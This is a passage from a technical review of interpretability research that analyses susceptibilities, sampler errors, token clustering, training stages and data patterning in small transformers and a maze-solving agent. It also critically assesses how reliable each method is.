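If the loss on a token tends to rise when random changes to a head's weights raise the average loss, the head probably helps to predict that token. The covariance is then positive, and the minus sign in the identity makes the susceptibility negative. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". If the token's loss tends to fall instead, the susceptibility is positive, and they say that the head suppresses the token.

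The second label is too strong for some tokens. The susceptibility uses the token's loss minus the average loss, so it is also positive for a token whose loss rises more slowly than the average. For example, a change to the weights might raise the average loss by 0.10 and the loss on one token by 0.04. The head helps to predict this token, yet such changes push the token's susceptibility in the positive direction. A positive value therefore shows only that the head helps predict the token less than it helps on average. In some of these cases, the head makes the prediction worse. Baker and colleagues also found almost no relation between their values and an existing measure of prediction and suppression, which is based on how a head's output directly raises or lowers each token's score.

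The responses depend on context as well as on the token. In one first-layer head, the token "to" in scientific papers has mostly positive values when it is the English word and mostly negative values when it is part of a typesetting command. In a second-layer head, a slash has a positive value inside a web address and a negative value between two alternatives.

Token responses can also explain differences between heads. One first-layer head had an unusually negative response to computer code, and the largest contribution came from spaces, which are common in code. The head's average response to a space was 27 per cent stronger than a neighbouring head's. Baker and colleagues estimated that this difference accounted for about a third of the gap between the two heads' total negative responses.

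### Principal components and the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues use principal component analysis to find patterns in the whole matrix. The first component is the weighted combination of heads along which the tokens' responses vary most, the second is the combination at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each layer has eight heads and therefore eight components, which together account for all the variance.

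The first component explains 95.34 per cent of the variance in layer 0 (the first layer) and 99.14 per cent in layer 1. All heads contribute to it about equally. Responses are positive for word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets, and negative for spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues interpret the component as word segmentation, meaning that the network has learned where words begin and end.

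The second component explains 1.83 per cent in layer 0 and 0.39 per cent in layer 1. It contrasts induction patterns with word endings in the data, and it gives the five heads of the known induction circuit one sign and the network's other eleven heads the opposite sign. Wang and colleagues had identified the circuit's two induction heads in layer 1, which work with two previous-token heads and one current-token head in layer 0. Baker and colleagues report that the second component also picks out the induction circuit in three more networks trained from different seeds, although the circuit occupies different heads in each.

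The match for the third component, with 0.73 and 0.11 per cent, is less clear. The component responds to closing brackets, and Wang and colleagues had already linked three of its five heads with positive weights to bracket matching by ablation, which removes a head's output and measures the damage. Another of the five seems to specialise in phrases made of a verb and a particle, and Baker and colleagues are unsure why it appears here.

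### Whether such small components can be trusted

A component with 0.39 per cent of the variance is not necessarily negligible beside a first component with 99.14 per cent, because the first may be large for reasons unrelated to differences between heads. If all heads contribute equally, the first component's share implies an average correlation between two heads' responses of about 0.95 in layer 0 and about 0.99 in layer 1.

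Part of that correlation could come from the formula. The susceptibility of a head contains the term ⟨K⟩_C⟨ΔL⟩_all, whose second factor is the same for all heads, so the term adds the same pattern across tokens to every column. This contribution may be large, because moving the whole network usually changes the loss on a token more than moving a single head does. Recalculating the matrix using only the covariance within each head would show how much of the first component remains, and would require no new samples.

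A better test of the smaller components is to exclude the first and compare how much of the remaining variance each of the other seven explains. If that variance were independent measurement error, each component would have about a seventh of it, or 14 per cent. The shares below come from dividing the published percentages, and Baker and colleagues do not present them in this form.

| Share of remaining variance | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | If all remaining components were equal |
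|---|---|---|---|
| Second component, after removing the first | 39% | 45% | 14% |
| Third component, after removing the first | 16% | 13% | 14% |
| Third component, after removing the first two | 26% | 23% | 17% |

The second component is about three times as large as an equal share. With more than 200,000 tokens, independent errors would produce nearly equal shares, so they cannot explain the excess. The third component does not stand out when only the first is removed, but it slightly exceeds an equal share when the second is removed too.

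The third component is also poorly separated from the fourth. When two components explain almost equal shares of the variance, small errors can mix them, which makes their weights on individual heads unreliable. In layer 1, the third component explains 0.11 per cent of the variance and the five after it together explain 0.36 per cent, so the fourth must explain at least 0.07 per cent. The third is therefore at most about one and a half times as large as the fourth. The second is 3.5 times as large as the third, so its direction is much more reliable.

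These calculations cannot exclude errors that many tokens share. All the values in one column come from the same few hundred sampled weight settings. If those samples are unrepresentative, they distort the responses of related tokens together, which can look like a real pattern. Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis with ten independent selections of 20,000 tokens per dataset and found the components stable. This tests whether the components depend on the choice of tokens, but it doesn't test for error from the chains, which is the same in every repetition.

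The other three seeds are a stronger check because each network needed its own chains. Eight heads can be split into two non-empty groups in 127 ways, so if every split were equally likely, a component would exactly match a known circuit in one layer of one network less than 1 per cent of the time. The splits are not equally likely, but sampling error is still an implausible explanation for the second component, because the circuit was found in four networks, on different heads each time.

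As a further check, Baker and colleagues measured the response to each dataset directly, by mixing a tenth of its text into the usual data, and compared it with the average response to the dataset's individual tokens. The averages should be ten times the direct values. The fitted slope was 9.8 and the correlation 0.96, although the two calculations used different batch sizes and numbers of draws. This agreement is evidence against errors specific to one set of chains, but the check can't detect a bias common to both.

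The comparison with simpler measures is weaker evidence of reliability. For a sample of heads and datasets, a token's susceptibility hardly correlated with its loss or with the change in its loss when the head was ablated. Baker and colleagues conclude that susceptibilities contain information the simpler measures lack. Pure noise would also correlate weakly with both measures, so this result supports their conclusion only because other evidence shows that the susceptibilities contain a signal.

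### Errors of the sampler

Baker and colleagues name sampling quality as the main limitation of their method, and write that the effect of the SGLD settings on estimated susceptibilities is poorly understood. A rough calculation with their settings shows how correlated the samples can be. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, the spring closes εγ/2, or 15 per cent, of the distance to the checkpoint at each step, so successive positions have a correlation of 0.85. If the sampler records every step, 100 draws are equivalent to about 8 independent ones for a quantity that varies with the displacement, or 16 for one that varies with its square. Four chains then provide the equivalent of about 30 to 65 independent samples for each head.

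The step size also causes errors. In a flat direction, ε = 0.001 makes the variance about 8 per cent larger than in the intended distribution. In steep directions each step overshoots, and where the loss curvature exceeds about 120, the overshoot grows at every step and the chain diverges.

Existing proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient of the loss to grow at most linearly with distance in weight space. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that even deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices, violate this condition. With N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so its gradient grows too quickly when there are two or more layers. Short SGLD chains near a checkpoint still often give good estimates in practice, and the paper lists why as an open problem.

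Deep linear networks are also useful for testing samplers, because their exact local learning coefficients are known. Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed networks with up to about 100 million weights, placed each at a solution with a known coefficient, and estimated the coefficient with five samplers over a range of step sizes. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs broke down numerically at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate.

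The most reliable sampler was SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which gives each weight its own step size, smaller where recent gradients have been large. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking networks by their coefficients. When its step was too large, the failure was obvious because the estimates were absurdly high or missing. Plain SGLD could return wrong values that looked plausible. It also consistently underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate solutions, although it was accurate at less degenerate ones. An apparent difference between two checkpoints could therefore come partly from the sampler.

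In a four-layer language model, where the correct values are unknown, the preconditioned sampler gave consistent estimates for attention heads throughout training, but plain SGLD did not. Baker and colleagues used plain SGLD. Their result on the induction circuit still holds up because it recurred across seeds, but individual values in the response matrix are less certain. The benchmark also only partly shows how accurate those values are, because it tests estimates of an average loss, while a susceptibility depends on how two losses vary together.

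An appendix to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes three ways poor settings can make an estimate unreliable. With a weak spring, high nβ and small steps, the sampler can continue the training and reach weights that perform better than the checkpoint. With a weak spring, low nβ and large steps, it can move so far away that the network performs no better than an arbitrary one. It can also stay where performance is so close to the checkpoint's that noise dominates the difference. The average performance along a chain can help detect all three problems, so these traces are worth publishing alongside the susceptibilities.

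### Costs and larger language models

The method takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own chains. For m components, k datasets and about 100 draws, Baker and colleagues estimate the compute for one checkpoint as 100·m·(T + kF), where T is the compute for a training step and F is the compute for calculating the loss on a batch. The token responses in their small model took about 50 hours on each of 16 A100 processors. They also ran the method on all 384 attention heads of two models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models trained on the Pile. One checkpoint cost about $2,000 for the model with 410 million parameters and about $5,000 for the one with 1.4 billion. Since then, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) has estimated susceptibilities for Gemma 2 9B, which has about nine billion parameters.

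Larger models also make the results harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues do not expect principal components alone to reveal much in a network that has learned many more patterns than it has heads. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) instead looked for clusters of tokens with similar responses. They studied the 14-million-parameter model Pythia-14M using 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 sections of the Pile. They sampled with a preconditioned form of SGLD.

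They first standardised the columns of the response matrix and then subtracted each token's mean across heads. This removes the pattern common to all heads, which would otherwise dominate the distances between tokens. The clusters therefore come entirely from what remains after the subtraction, and it was unclear whether this kind of remainder was reliable for the smaller model.

Next, they linked each token to those with the most similar responses. They measured how isolated a group is by its conductance, roughly the share of its members' links that lead outside the group. Conductance is near 0 for an isolated group and near 1 for a random one. Starting from one token, their algorithm ranks the others by how easily a random walk along the links reaches them, then cuts the ranking at the point that gives the group the lowest conductance. It then removes that group and starts again from another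 token.

This produced 510 clusters. They separate asterisks used for multiplication from asterisks that mark emphasis, and opening quotation marks from closing ones. Some clusters combine different tokens with the same function, such as the letters h, u, y, o and w used as variables after a multiplication sign. A language model described the clusters, and the researchers reviewed its descriptions. They judged that most clusters in a random sample of 30 had a single theme covering more than 90 per cent of the members.

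Gordon and colleagues also offer an explanation for why clusters form. Imagine a table of probabilities with a row for every context and a column for every possible next token. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, breaks this table into patterns called modes. In an artificial language where a full stop comes before either a capitalised word or a new line, there are two modes: one for the average continuation and one for the contrast between the two options. The response to a token y in context x is then a weighted sum,

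χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy)·χ_αβ − χ̄.

The weights s_αβ depend only on the text and measure how much each pair of modes accounts for y following x. The χ_αβ are the network's responses to those pairs, and the constant χ̄ makes the average response zero. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, and so similar responses. The reverse does not hold, because two tokens can also have similar responses when the network has not learned to distinguish them. The modes of real text are unknown, so any link between a cluster and a particular mode remains a hypothesis.

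Gordon and colleagues checked their clusters against sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They counted a match when a feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on the tokens of other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) had a match. The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for the smaller one. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the percentage, since several features can be active on one token while each token belongs to at most one cluster. The matches show that two quite different methods find some of the same regularities, but not that the unmatched clusters are errors or that either method has found the units in which the network computes.

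The researchers then recalculated the links between tokens using responses from larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The original clusters still had a conductance well below 1, compared with about 1 for random groups. But random groups are an easy standard to beat, because many clusters consist of repeated occurrences of one token, which would probably have similar responses in any competent language model. A stricter test would compare each cluster with random selections of the same tokens in other contexts.

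A new search for clusters in the larger models found only 241 to 358, although larger models should respond to more patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes less accurate with more weights, that distances become noisier with more heads, and that learning more patterns blurs the boundaries between clusters. Until these explanations are tested, the number of clusters is a poor measure of how much structure a model contains.

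### An agent in a small maze

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a network that learns from rewards. The network controls a mouse in an 11-by-11 grid and earns a reward when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese, with more for a shorter route. The loss is replaced by regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the expected reward under the network's policy, its rule for choosing moves. The perturbation gives extra weight to one starting arrangement of mouse and cheese. The six components are three blocks that process the image of the grid, two general-purpose layers and a final layer that chooses the move.

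In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of the training episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent typically learned in three phases. It first moved up or left at random regardless of the layout, then headed for the top-left corner, and finally went to the cheese wherever it was.

Even in the first phase, when the policy ignored the layout, the responses separated arrangements where moving up and left could reach the cheese from those where it could not. Elliott and colleagues see this as a latent geometric understanding of the environment. A simpler explanation is that small changes to the weights hardly ever lead to a reward in the second group, so the regret there barely varies and its covariances are close to zero. The rules of the task can therefore produce the difference before the network represents anything about geometry.

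Some of the unreachable arrangements nevertheless formed distinct streaks in plots of the responses. In these arrangements, the cheese was next to the top-left corner and the mouse was on a path that just missed it. Elliott and colleagues suspected that these near misses help the agent move from the second phase to the third, so they removed the near misses from training. Of 100 runs without them, 67 reached the third phase, compared with 89 of 100 when other arrangements were removed and 96 of 105 when nothing was removed. The difference between 67 and 89 is nearly four times its standard error, which is good evidence that the near misses matter for learning. It is weaker evidence that the network already represented them specially, because someone could have identified the near misses from the rules of the game without measuring a response.

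At the start of the third phase, the agent reached the cheese almost optimally from everywhere, yet the responses formed two groups, one for the arrangements that corner-seeking had already solved and one for the rest. Elliott and colleagues propose that the network keeps a simpler procedure for the first group and uses a more complex one for the second. The groups moved closer together later in training, while the policy hardly changed.

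A second experiment placed the cheese uniformly at random from the beginning, so the task favoured no direction. Of 101 networks, 79 per cent still responded differently for one or two of the four main directions than for the diagonals. A direction counted as special only if almost all responses for it lay below almost all responses for the diagonals. Left and up were each special in about 30 per cent of the networks, right in 22 per cent and down in 20 per cent. Similarly, a cooling magnet becomes magnetised in a particular direction although the laws governing it favour none. Averaging over many networks would largely conceal these differences, as in the double-well example.

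Elliott and colleagues tested whether the preferences affect how the network works by using activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the network's internal activity to change its behaviour. On average, the agent was harder to steer away from the special directions than from the others. This check is valuable because it acts on activity rather than weights and does not rely on SGLD. Because the result is an average, it does not show whether every special direction has a separate mechanism behind it. The special directions also had the lowest average regret when the weights varied under the local posterior, but that result is less independent because it depends on the same kind of sampling. Changing the mix of training arrangements made some directions more likely than others to become special, so the preferences depend on both the data and the seed.

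## Measurements repeated over the course of training

The response matrix of a finished network does not show when its structure formed. Researchers therefore repeat the measurement at successive checkpoints, hoping to find reorganisations that are not visible in the loss curve. The best test case is the three-million-weight language model that Baker and colleagues studied, because researchers have followed its training with several methods.

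### Stages in the learning coefficient

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained this model for 50,000 steps without altering the data and estimated its local learning coefficient throughout. A lower coefficient means that more nearby weight settings perform almost equally well.

The coefficient rose during some periods and fell during others, and Hoogland and colleagues used the plateaus in its curve as boundaries between stages. They justify this by analogy with Bayesian transitions, but acknowledge that the connection between those transitions and ordinary training is not yet understood.

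The plateaus divide the run into five stages. Up to about step 900, the network learned which tokens commonly follow which. It then learned longer common sequences. Previous-token heads began to form in the third stage, which ended near step 9,000, and induction heads in the fourth, which ended near step 17,500. The fifth stage covers the remaining two-thirds of training, and its main change is unknown. Hoogland and colleagues used separate measures to identify what happened in each stage, such as how strongly a head attends to the previous token, so the match is evidence that the boundaries mark changes in what the network learned. Runs with other seeds divided into similar stages.

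They found four stages in a second network, with about 50,000 weights, which predicts a number using examples of a linear relationship given in its input. This network first learned to give the best answer possible without using the examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialised in the kind of data it was trained on. Summary statistics of the Hessian did not clearly show the boundaries between these stages. This may be partly because second derivatives are zero both where the loss is flat and where it rises with the fourth power of the distance, whereas the learning coefficient distinguishes the two.

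The exact boundaries depend on the method used to find them. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve and searched for points where its slope, measured against the logarithm of training time, was close to zero. That slope equals the change per step multiplied by the number of steps so far. The same change per step therefore gives a slope ten times as large at step 10,000 as at step 1,000, which makes plateaus easier to find early in training. The coefficient is a single number for the whole network, so two simultaneous changes can cancel out, as they can in the loss. The journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), no longer has "drives" in its title and describes the evidence for a link as suggestive.

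### The induction layer and the spacing fin

A response matrix has separate entries for each token and component, so it can show changes that would cancel out in a single number. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) measured susceptibilities over the same training run, using Baker and colleagues' sampler settings. Their matrix has a row for each of 260,000 tokens and a column for each of the 16 attention heads across both layers.

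They drew it with UMAP, which finds each point's nearest neighbours (here, 45) in the full 16-dimensional space and arranges the points so that neighbours stay close together. They made pictures for steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, chosen from the stage boundaries of Hoogland and colleagues. The pictures are therefore not independent evidence for those boundaries.

In each picture, the tokens form a long, thin body. Its length corresponds to the first principal component, which accounts for 98.81 per cent of the variance at step 900 and 95.19 per cent at the end of training. At step 9,000, induction tokens and word endings are mixed across the width of the body. By step 17,500, induction tokens form a layer along one side and word endings lie along the other.

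Numerical measurements also reflect this layer. Among induction tokens, the second principal component's share of the variance rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent between steps 9,000 and 17,500. The average response to these tokens changed slowly from about step 2,000, then rapidly from some point before step 10,000. An earlier study by George Wang and others measured the connection between previous-token and induction heads directly from the weights and found that it also strengthened from about step 2,000, and faster from about step 8,500.

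The responses date the circuit to roughly the right period, but no earlier than a direct measure does. Unlike a direct measure, they can be used without knowing in advance which heads to examine, although Wang and colleagues did need to know which tokens to label as induction. The second component is less specific here than when Baker and colleagues analysed each layer separately. With both layers in one matrix, it mainly contrasts the heads of the first layer with those of the second, and the circuit's heads stand out only within their own layer. Some of the rise from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent could therefore reflect a general difference between the layers.

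The new finding is about spacing tokens, such as spaces, tabs and line breaks. At step 900 they are spread evenly along the body. From about step 1,000 their average response falls in both layers, and by step 9,000 some of them have separated from the body and formed an isolated cluster. One end of the cluster is attached to the body by step 17,500. By the end of training both ends are attached and the cluster sticks out from the body. Wang and colleagues call it the spacing fin. Its tokens follow other spacing tokens, and those nearer the outer edge follow more of them, in some cases several hundred.

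Wang and colleagues also calculated each head's average response for spacing tokens preceded by at least *n* other spacing tokens, for *n* from 1 to 80. The averages shift as *n* grows, so the pattern exists in the responses themselves as well as in the picture. They conclude that the network develops a structure for distinguishing and counting spacing tokens, but they have no explanation of how it would work.

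The responses may approach a common point as a run of spaces gets longer even if the network does not count the spaces. After a long run, another space is almost certain, and its loss probably stays near zero under any small change to the weights. If a token's loss is constant, its susceptibility formula reduces to a value that depends on the head but not on the token. The responses would then converge because the prediction becomes more certain. Comparing these spaces with other tokens that the network predicts equally confidently would separate this explanation from counting.

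The overall arrangement, including the layer of induction tokens and the fin, recurs in three more networks trained from different seeds. The sequence of events is less consistent. The spacing tokens separated from the body in only two of the four networks, although a brief separation could have been missed with four pictures per network. Wang and colleagues expect the fin to depend on their tokenizer, which leaves many spaces as separate tokens. Other researchers have since tried to suppress the fin by changing the training data.

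It is also unclear whether the fin's formation is visible in the loss. Averaging the loss over all tokens could easily obscure it, but the loss on spacing tokens alone, split by the number of preceding spaces, might show the same change at the same time and would need no sampling.

### How projections can invent development

UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than large distances, and it tends to draw points at a uniform density even when the data are unevenly spread. The length of the fin, the width of the gap around the separated cluster and the shape of the body are therefore unreliable. Wang and colleagues redrew the pictures using neighbour counts from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear in all of them. This check excludes features that depend on one setting, but not distortions that UMAP produces at every setting.

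The fin does not appear in a plot of the first three principal components. These components account for 98.39 per cent of the variance, so the differences that separate the fin must lie mostly in the remaining 1.61 per cent. UMAP can show these differences because, with so many tokens, each one has neighbours at almost the same position along the main component, and smaller differences then determine which are closest. For the same reason, UMAP would also show small sampling errors that related tokens share. Such errors are unlikely to explain the fin as a whole, because it recurs in four networks, but they could still affect its separation and reattachment, which vary between seeds.

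Principal components can mislead in another way when the points are successive moments of training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a path made of purely random steps in a space with many more dimensions than there are steps. In such a space the steps are almost at right angles to one another, so the distance between two points on the path depends only on the number of steps between them. Principal component analysis then gives practically the same result for every such path. After t of n steps, the position along component k is proportional to

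cos(πkt/n),

and the component accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is 61 per cent for the first component and 15 per cent for the second.

The first component therefore moves smoothly from one extreme to the other, while the second goes out and comes back. Plotted against each other, they trace a parabola that turns halfway through the run. Someone looking for developmental stages could mistake the turn for a boundary between two of them, although nothing special happened there. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also recorded the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, during training. In the middle of training, the network's projected path strongly resembled a random walk, apart from additional movement along the first component, which they attribute to drift in a consistent direction.

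This result undermines any training stage identified only by a bend in a network's projected path. It doesn't affect the second component in the embryology study, because the points there are tokens at a single checkpoint, not successive steps of a walk. It also doesn't affect the stages identified by Hoogland and colleagues, who calculated their coefficient without a projection and cite the difficulty of low-dimensional pictures as a reason.

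### Splitting the loss by example and direction

A model can improve during a long plateau in its loss. Gopalani and Hu (2025) found in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* that transformers' attention slowly improves during a plateau, before the loss falls abruptly. Intervening directly on the attention significantly changed how long the plateau lasted, which is stronger evidence that attention affects the plateau than the timing alone.

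In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such progress without choosing in advance which ability to track. Some reorganisations, including the formation of induction heads, are known to coincide with visible drops in the loss. They argue that many others are hidden in the average loss because they happen at different times for different examples. A single example may also depend on several abilities, so they further split each example's loss by direction in weight space.

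Suppose that between two checkpoints the weights move by Δw. For an example x and a set of perpendicular directions b of length one, the change in loss is approximately

ΔL(x) ≈ Σ_b [(b·∇L(x))(b·Δw) + ½κ_b(x)(b·Δw)²],

where κ_b(x) is the curvature of the example's loss in direction b. Each term is the part of the change that the method allocates to one direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues add up these parts through training, which gives a separate loss curve for every example and direction, and then group examples with similar curves. They call the method POLCA, short for Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation. They chose the directions by taking the one in which the training loss curved most strongly at each of a series of checkpoints, after removing directions already in the set.

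They first trained a transformer with nine million weights to add three-digit numbers. Different digits of the answer had clearly different loss curves, so grouping by ordinary loss was enough to recover the digit positions. It did not recover carrying, the step in which a sum of ten or more adds one to the next digit. The highest proportion of carries in any group was only 51.4 per cent, which is close to chance, because random digits produce a carry into the tens 45 per cent of the time and into the hundreds 49.5 per cent. With POLCA, the highest proportion was 97.3 per cent.

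Kangaslahti and colleagues then counted groups with a hidden breakthrough. They dated a breakthrough by the sharpest change in a curve's slope, and called it hidden if it came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

| Method | Highest proportion of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each example | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
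| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Random directions recover carrying almost as well as the chosen ones, so this result doesn't depend on finding directions with a special meaning. The search also somewhat favours POLCA, because it takes the best group from up to 50 directions, whereas ordinary loss provides only one set of groups. Late breakthroughs, however, appear mainly in the high-curvature directions. These directions may matter for learning, or random directions may capture too little of the network's movement to reveal them.

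The dating rule is also weak evidence that a change was abrupt, because every curve has a point where its slope changes most, even if the curve is smooth or consists of noise. For a falling loss, the published formula finds where the fall levels off, not where it begins, unless the sign is reversed, so an event that started before step 1,000 can count as hidden.

Contributions from different directions can also cancel. If an example's loss rises by 0.3 along one direction and falls by 0.3 along another, its total loss stays the same, but the curve for the second direction falls. Kangaslahti and colleagues kept only directions in which the average loss fell and, within each, discarded examples whose loss rose. In the addition task, this removed 47 per cent of the examples on average. They infer that a given direction is irrelevant to learning many of the examples. But about half the examples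 would also be removed if the contributions were mostly noise around a small average improvement. Selecting the examples that improved also guarantees falling curves.

They also applied the method to a language model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They kept 26 of 30 directions, and 22 of these had at least one group that they could describe with simple grammatical labels. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, noun phrases that restate a preceding noun formed one group, and similar phrases, such as items in a list, formed another. As one group's loss rose, the other's fell. Groups based on ordinary loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training. The grammatical groups suggest that POLCA finds real regularities, but it would help to know how often random groups of the same size qualify for a simple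 label.

Nobody has shown that POLCA finds the same events as susceptibilities or the learning coefficient, because the published studies applied them to different networks. They may not agree, because POLCA describes the path that training took, while the other two methods describe the loss around each checkpoint, including directions in which the network never moved. Running POLCA on the checkpoints of the three-million-weight model would test this directly. If the methods agree, induction tokens should form a group whose loss falls between about steps 8,500 and 17,500, and tokens in long runs of spaces should form another whose loss changes earlier.

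### A data parameter with a known threshold

In the studies so far, nobody knew in advance where a transition should occur. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, used data from a physical model with a known threshold. In that model, percolation, each site of a lattice is occupied with probability h, and a state percolates if a connected cluster of occupied sites reaches from the bottom to the top. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights on percolating states of a 16 × 16 lattice, with h drawn uniformly between 0.35 and 0.6. The network received h and predicted the sites one at a time, row by row from the bottom.

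The perturbation is a small change in h, which gives more weight to states with more occupied sites. If K(x) is the number of occupied sites in state x and ℓ(x, w) the network's loss on it, the susceptibility is

χ(h) = −(1/(h(1 − h))) Cov_w(φ(w), Cov_x(K(x), ℓ(x, w))).

The inner covariance is over lattice states, and the outer one is over weights from a local posterior around the checkpoint. The observable φ is the average loss at the same value of h.

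This response was negative below h ≈ 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above it. It shrank towards zero everywhere as training continued. Hitchcock and colleagues interpret this as calibration. The network first fits the middle of the range best and then learns the rest, which would happen with many kinds of data and has little to do with percolation.

Most sites are free to be occupied or empty, and these sites dominate the loss. To isolate percolation, Hitchcock and colleagues calculated a masked susceptibility that includes only the losses at critical sites, which must be occupied for the state to percolate, given the sites the network has already seen. The masked susceptibility was positive throughout the range and fell steadily as h increased, at every stage of training. They took this to mean that percolation is easier to learn from data with small h.

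To test this, they retrained the network with h drawn from a distribution proportional to exp(αh) on the same range, so that negative α favours small h. They gave each network the lower eight rows of states from the same uniform mixture of h, let it generate the upper eight, and measured the height of the tallest cluster. As predicted, networks trained mostly on small h learned to produce tall clusters sooner, and those trained mostly on large h learned later.

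The retraining supports using the masked susceptibility to choose data, but it doesn't establish what the susceptibility measures. The susceptibility adds up the losses at critical sites without dividing by the number of sites. A sparse lattice offers fewer alternative paths, so it probably has more critical sites, and the response could be larger at small h for that reason alone. More critical sites would also give the network more training on the relevant predictions, so this explanation fits the retraining result too.

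Simpler measures did somewhat worse. The loss did not change steadily with h, and the size of its gradient was too noisy to rank the values of h. The alignment between the gradient of the loss at a given h and the gradient at critical sites ranked the values consistently, but it changed sign twice while the network was learning percolation. Because this alignment needs no posterior sampling, it is probably the baseline to outperform.

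On an infinite lattice, percolation begins at h ≈ 0.59275. Hitchcock and colleagues saw nothing special near this value, which they attribute to the small lattice. They did not design the experiment to study the threshold, and the training range ends only about 0.007 above it, too close to show both sides of a peak. They also discarded every state that did not percolate, so the data cannot show the usual sign of the transition, a sharp rise in the proportion of states that percolate.

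Even with a larger lattice and a wider range, a transition in the data might not produce one in the network. The network's response to h also depends on how its weights affect the loss, and a small change in the weights may have similar effects on both sides of the threshold. Conversely, a network can reorganise during training while h stays fixed.

A second experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues did find a change during training. A transformer with about 433,000 weights learned to predict the motion of 64 colliding particles in a box, and the perturbation gave more weight to states with strong collision forces. The response of the attention heads changed quickly from positive to negative as the loss on colliding particles fell rapidly, while the response of the whole network stayed flat. A susceptibility that covers the whole network can thus miss a change that is clear in one component,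 although here the loss on colliding particles showed the change just as well. Hitchcock and colleagues used the same sampler settings at all checkpoints but did not systematically test others, so the exact timing of the sign change is less certain than its direction.

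## Retraining on data chosen from measured responses

A biased sampler or a distorted projection can produce patterns in a response matrix that have nothing to do with learning. Retraining is a harder test because the matrix has to predict how changing the data affects a new network. Hitchcock and colleagues included a simple check of this kind in their percolation experiment. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) invert the matrix to calculate what change in the data should produce a chosen change in a network's internal structure. They call this procedure patterning.

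### From a target to a change in the data

Let μ be a list of averages under the local posterior, one for each component, such as the average excess loss when a single attention head's weights vary. Let dh be a list of small changes to the data, one for each kind of text. For small enough changes the response is linear:

dμ = χ dh.

Here χ has a row for each component and a column for each kind of text, the reverse of the layout used so far, and the equation omits the constant factor nβ. To find the data change for a chosen dμ, one solves for dh. There may be many solutions, or none if the available data cannot produce the target. The pseudo-inverse χ† covers both cases:

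dh = χ† dμ.

This gives the data change whose predicted response is closest to the target in the least-squares sense. If several changes come equally close, it gives the smallest.

As a constructed example, suppose there are two heads, A and B, and two kinds of text, computer code and patents. Code moves A by 2 units and B by 1 for each unit of h, while patents move A by 1 and B by 2. To raise A by 0.3 and leave B unchanged, the solution is to raise the share of code by 0.2 and lower the share of patents by 0.1. A then changes by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and B by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

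The calculation becomes fragile when both heads respond almost identically to both kinds of text. The table shows how the solution changes as the weaker response, which was 1 in the example, varies. The target stays the same, and the stronger response stays at 2.

| Weaker response | Change in code | Change in patents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 1.05 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| 1.90 | 1.54 | −1.46 |
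| 1.95 | 3.04 | −2.96 |

An error of 0.05 hardly matters in the first case, but it doubles the answer when the true value is 1.90. Applying the wrong answer would move A by 0.45 and B by −0.15, even if the response stayed linear. The changes are also impossible, since a share of the data cannot rise by 154 percentage points.

The matrix's small singular values cause the trouble. Each singular value measures how strongly one independent pattern of data change affects the components. When the weaker response is 1.90, adding equal amounts of both texts moves the heads in the same direction with strength 3.9, while exchanging one text for the other moves them in opposite directions with strength 0.1. Elliott and Murfet point out that because the pseudo-inverse divides by these strengths, an error δ in a singular value σ becomes an error of about δ/σ² in the inverse.

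They recommend replacing 1/σ with σ/(σ² + c), where c is a small constant. With c = 0.1, the prescription in the example becomes a feasible 0.17 for code and −0.10 for patents. But it would move A by 0.16 and B by 0.14, so the stable calculation loses most of the separation between the heads.

Real response matrices have this problem too. In the three-million-weight language model, the first principal component accounts for 95.75 per cent of the variance and the fifth for 0.24 per cent. Reaching a target along the fifth would need a data change about twenty times as large as reaching a target of the same size along the first.

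### Hastening and preventing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet avoided most of this difficulty by choosing a target along a single component. The second component contrasts the heads of the induction circuit with the other heads and has a matching pattern of positive and negative values across tokens. If the target is exactly this contrast, the solution is to reweight tokens in proportion to their values in this pattern, and errors in the smaller singular values do not affect it.

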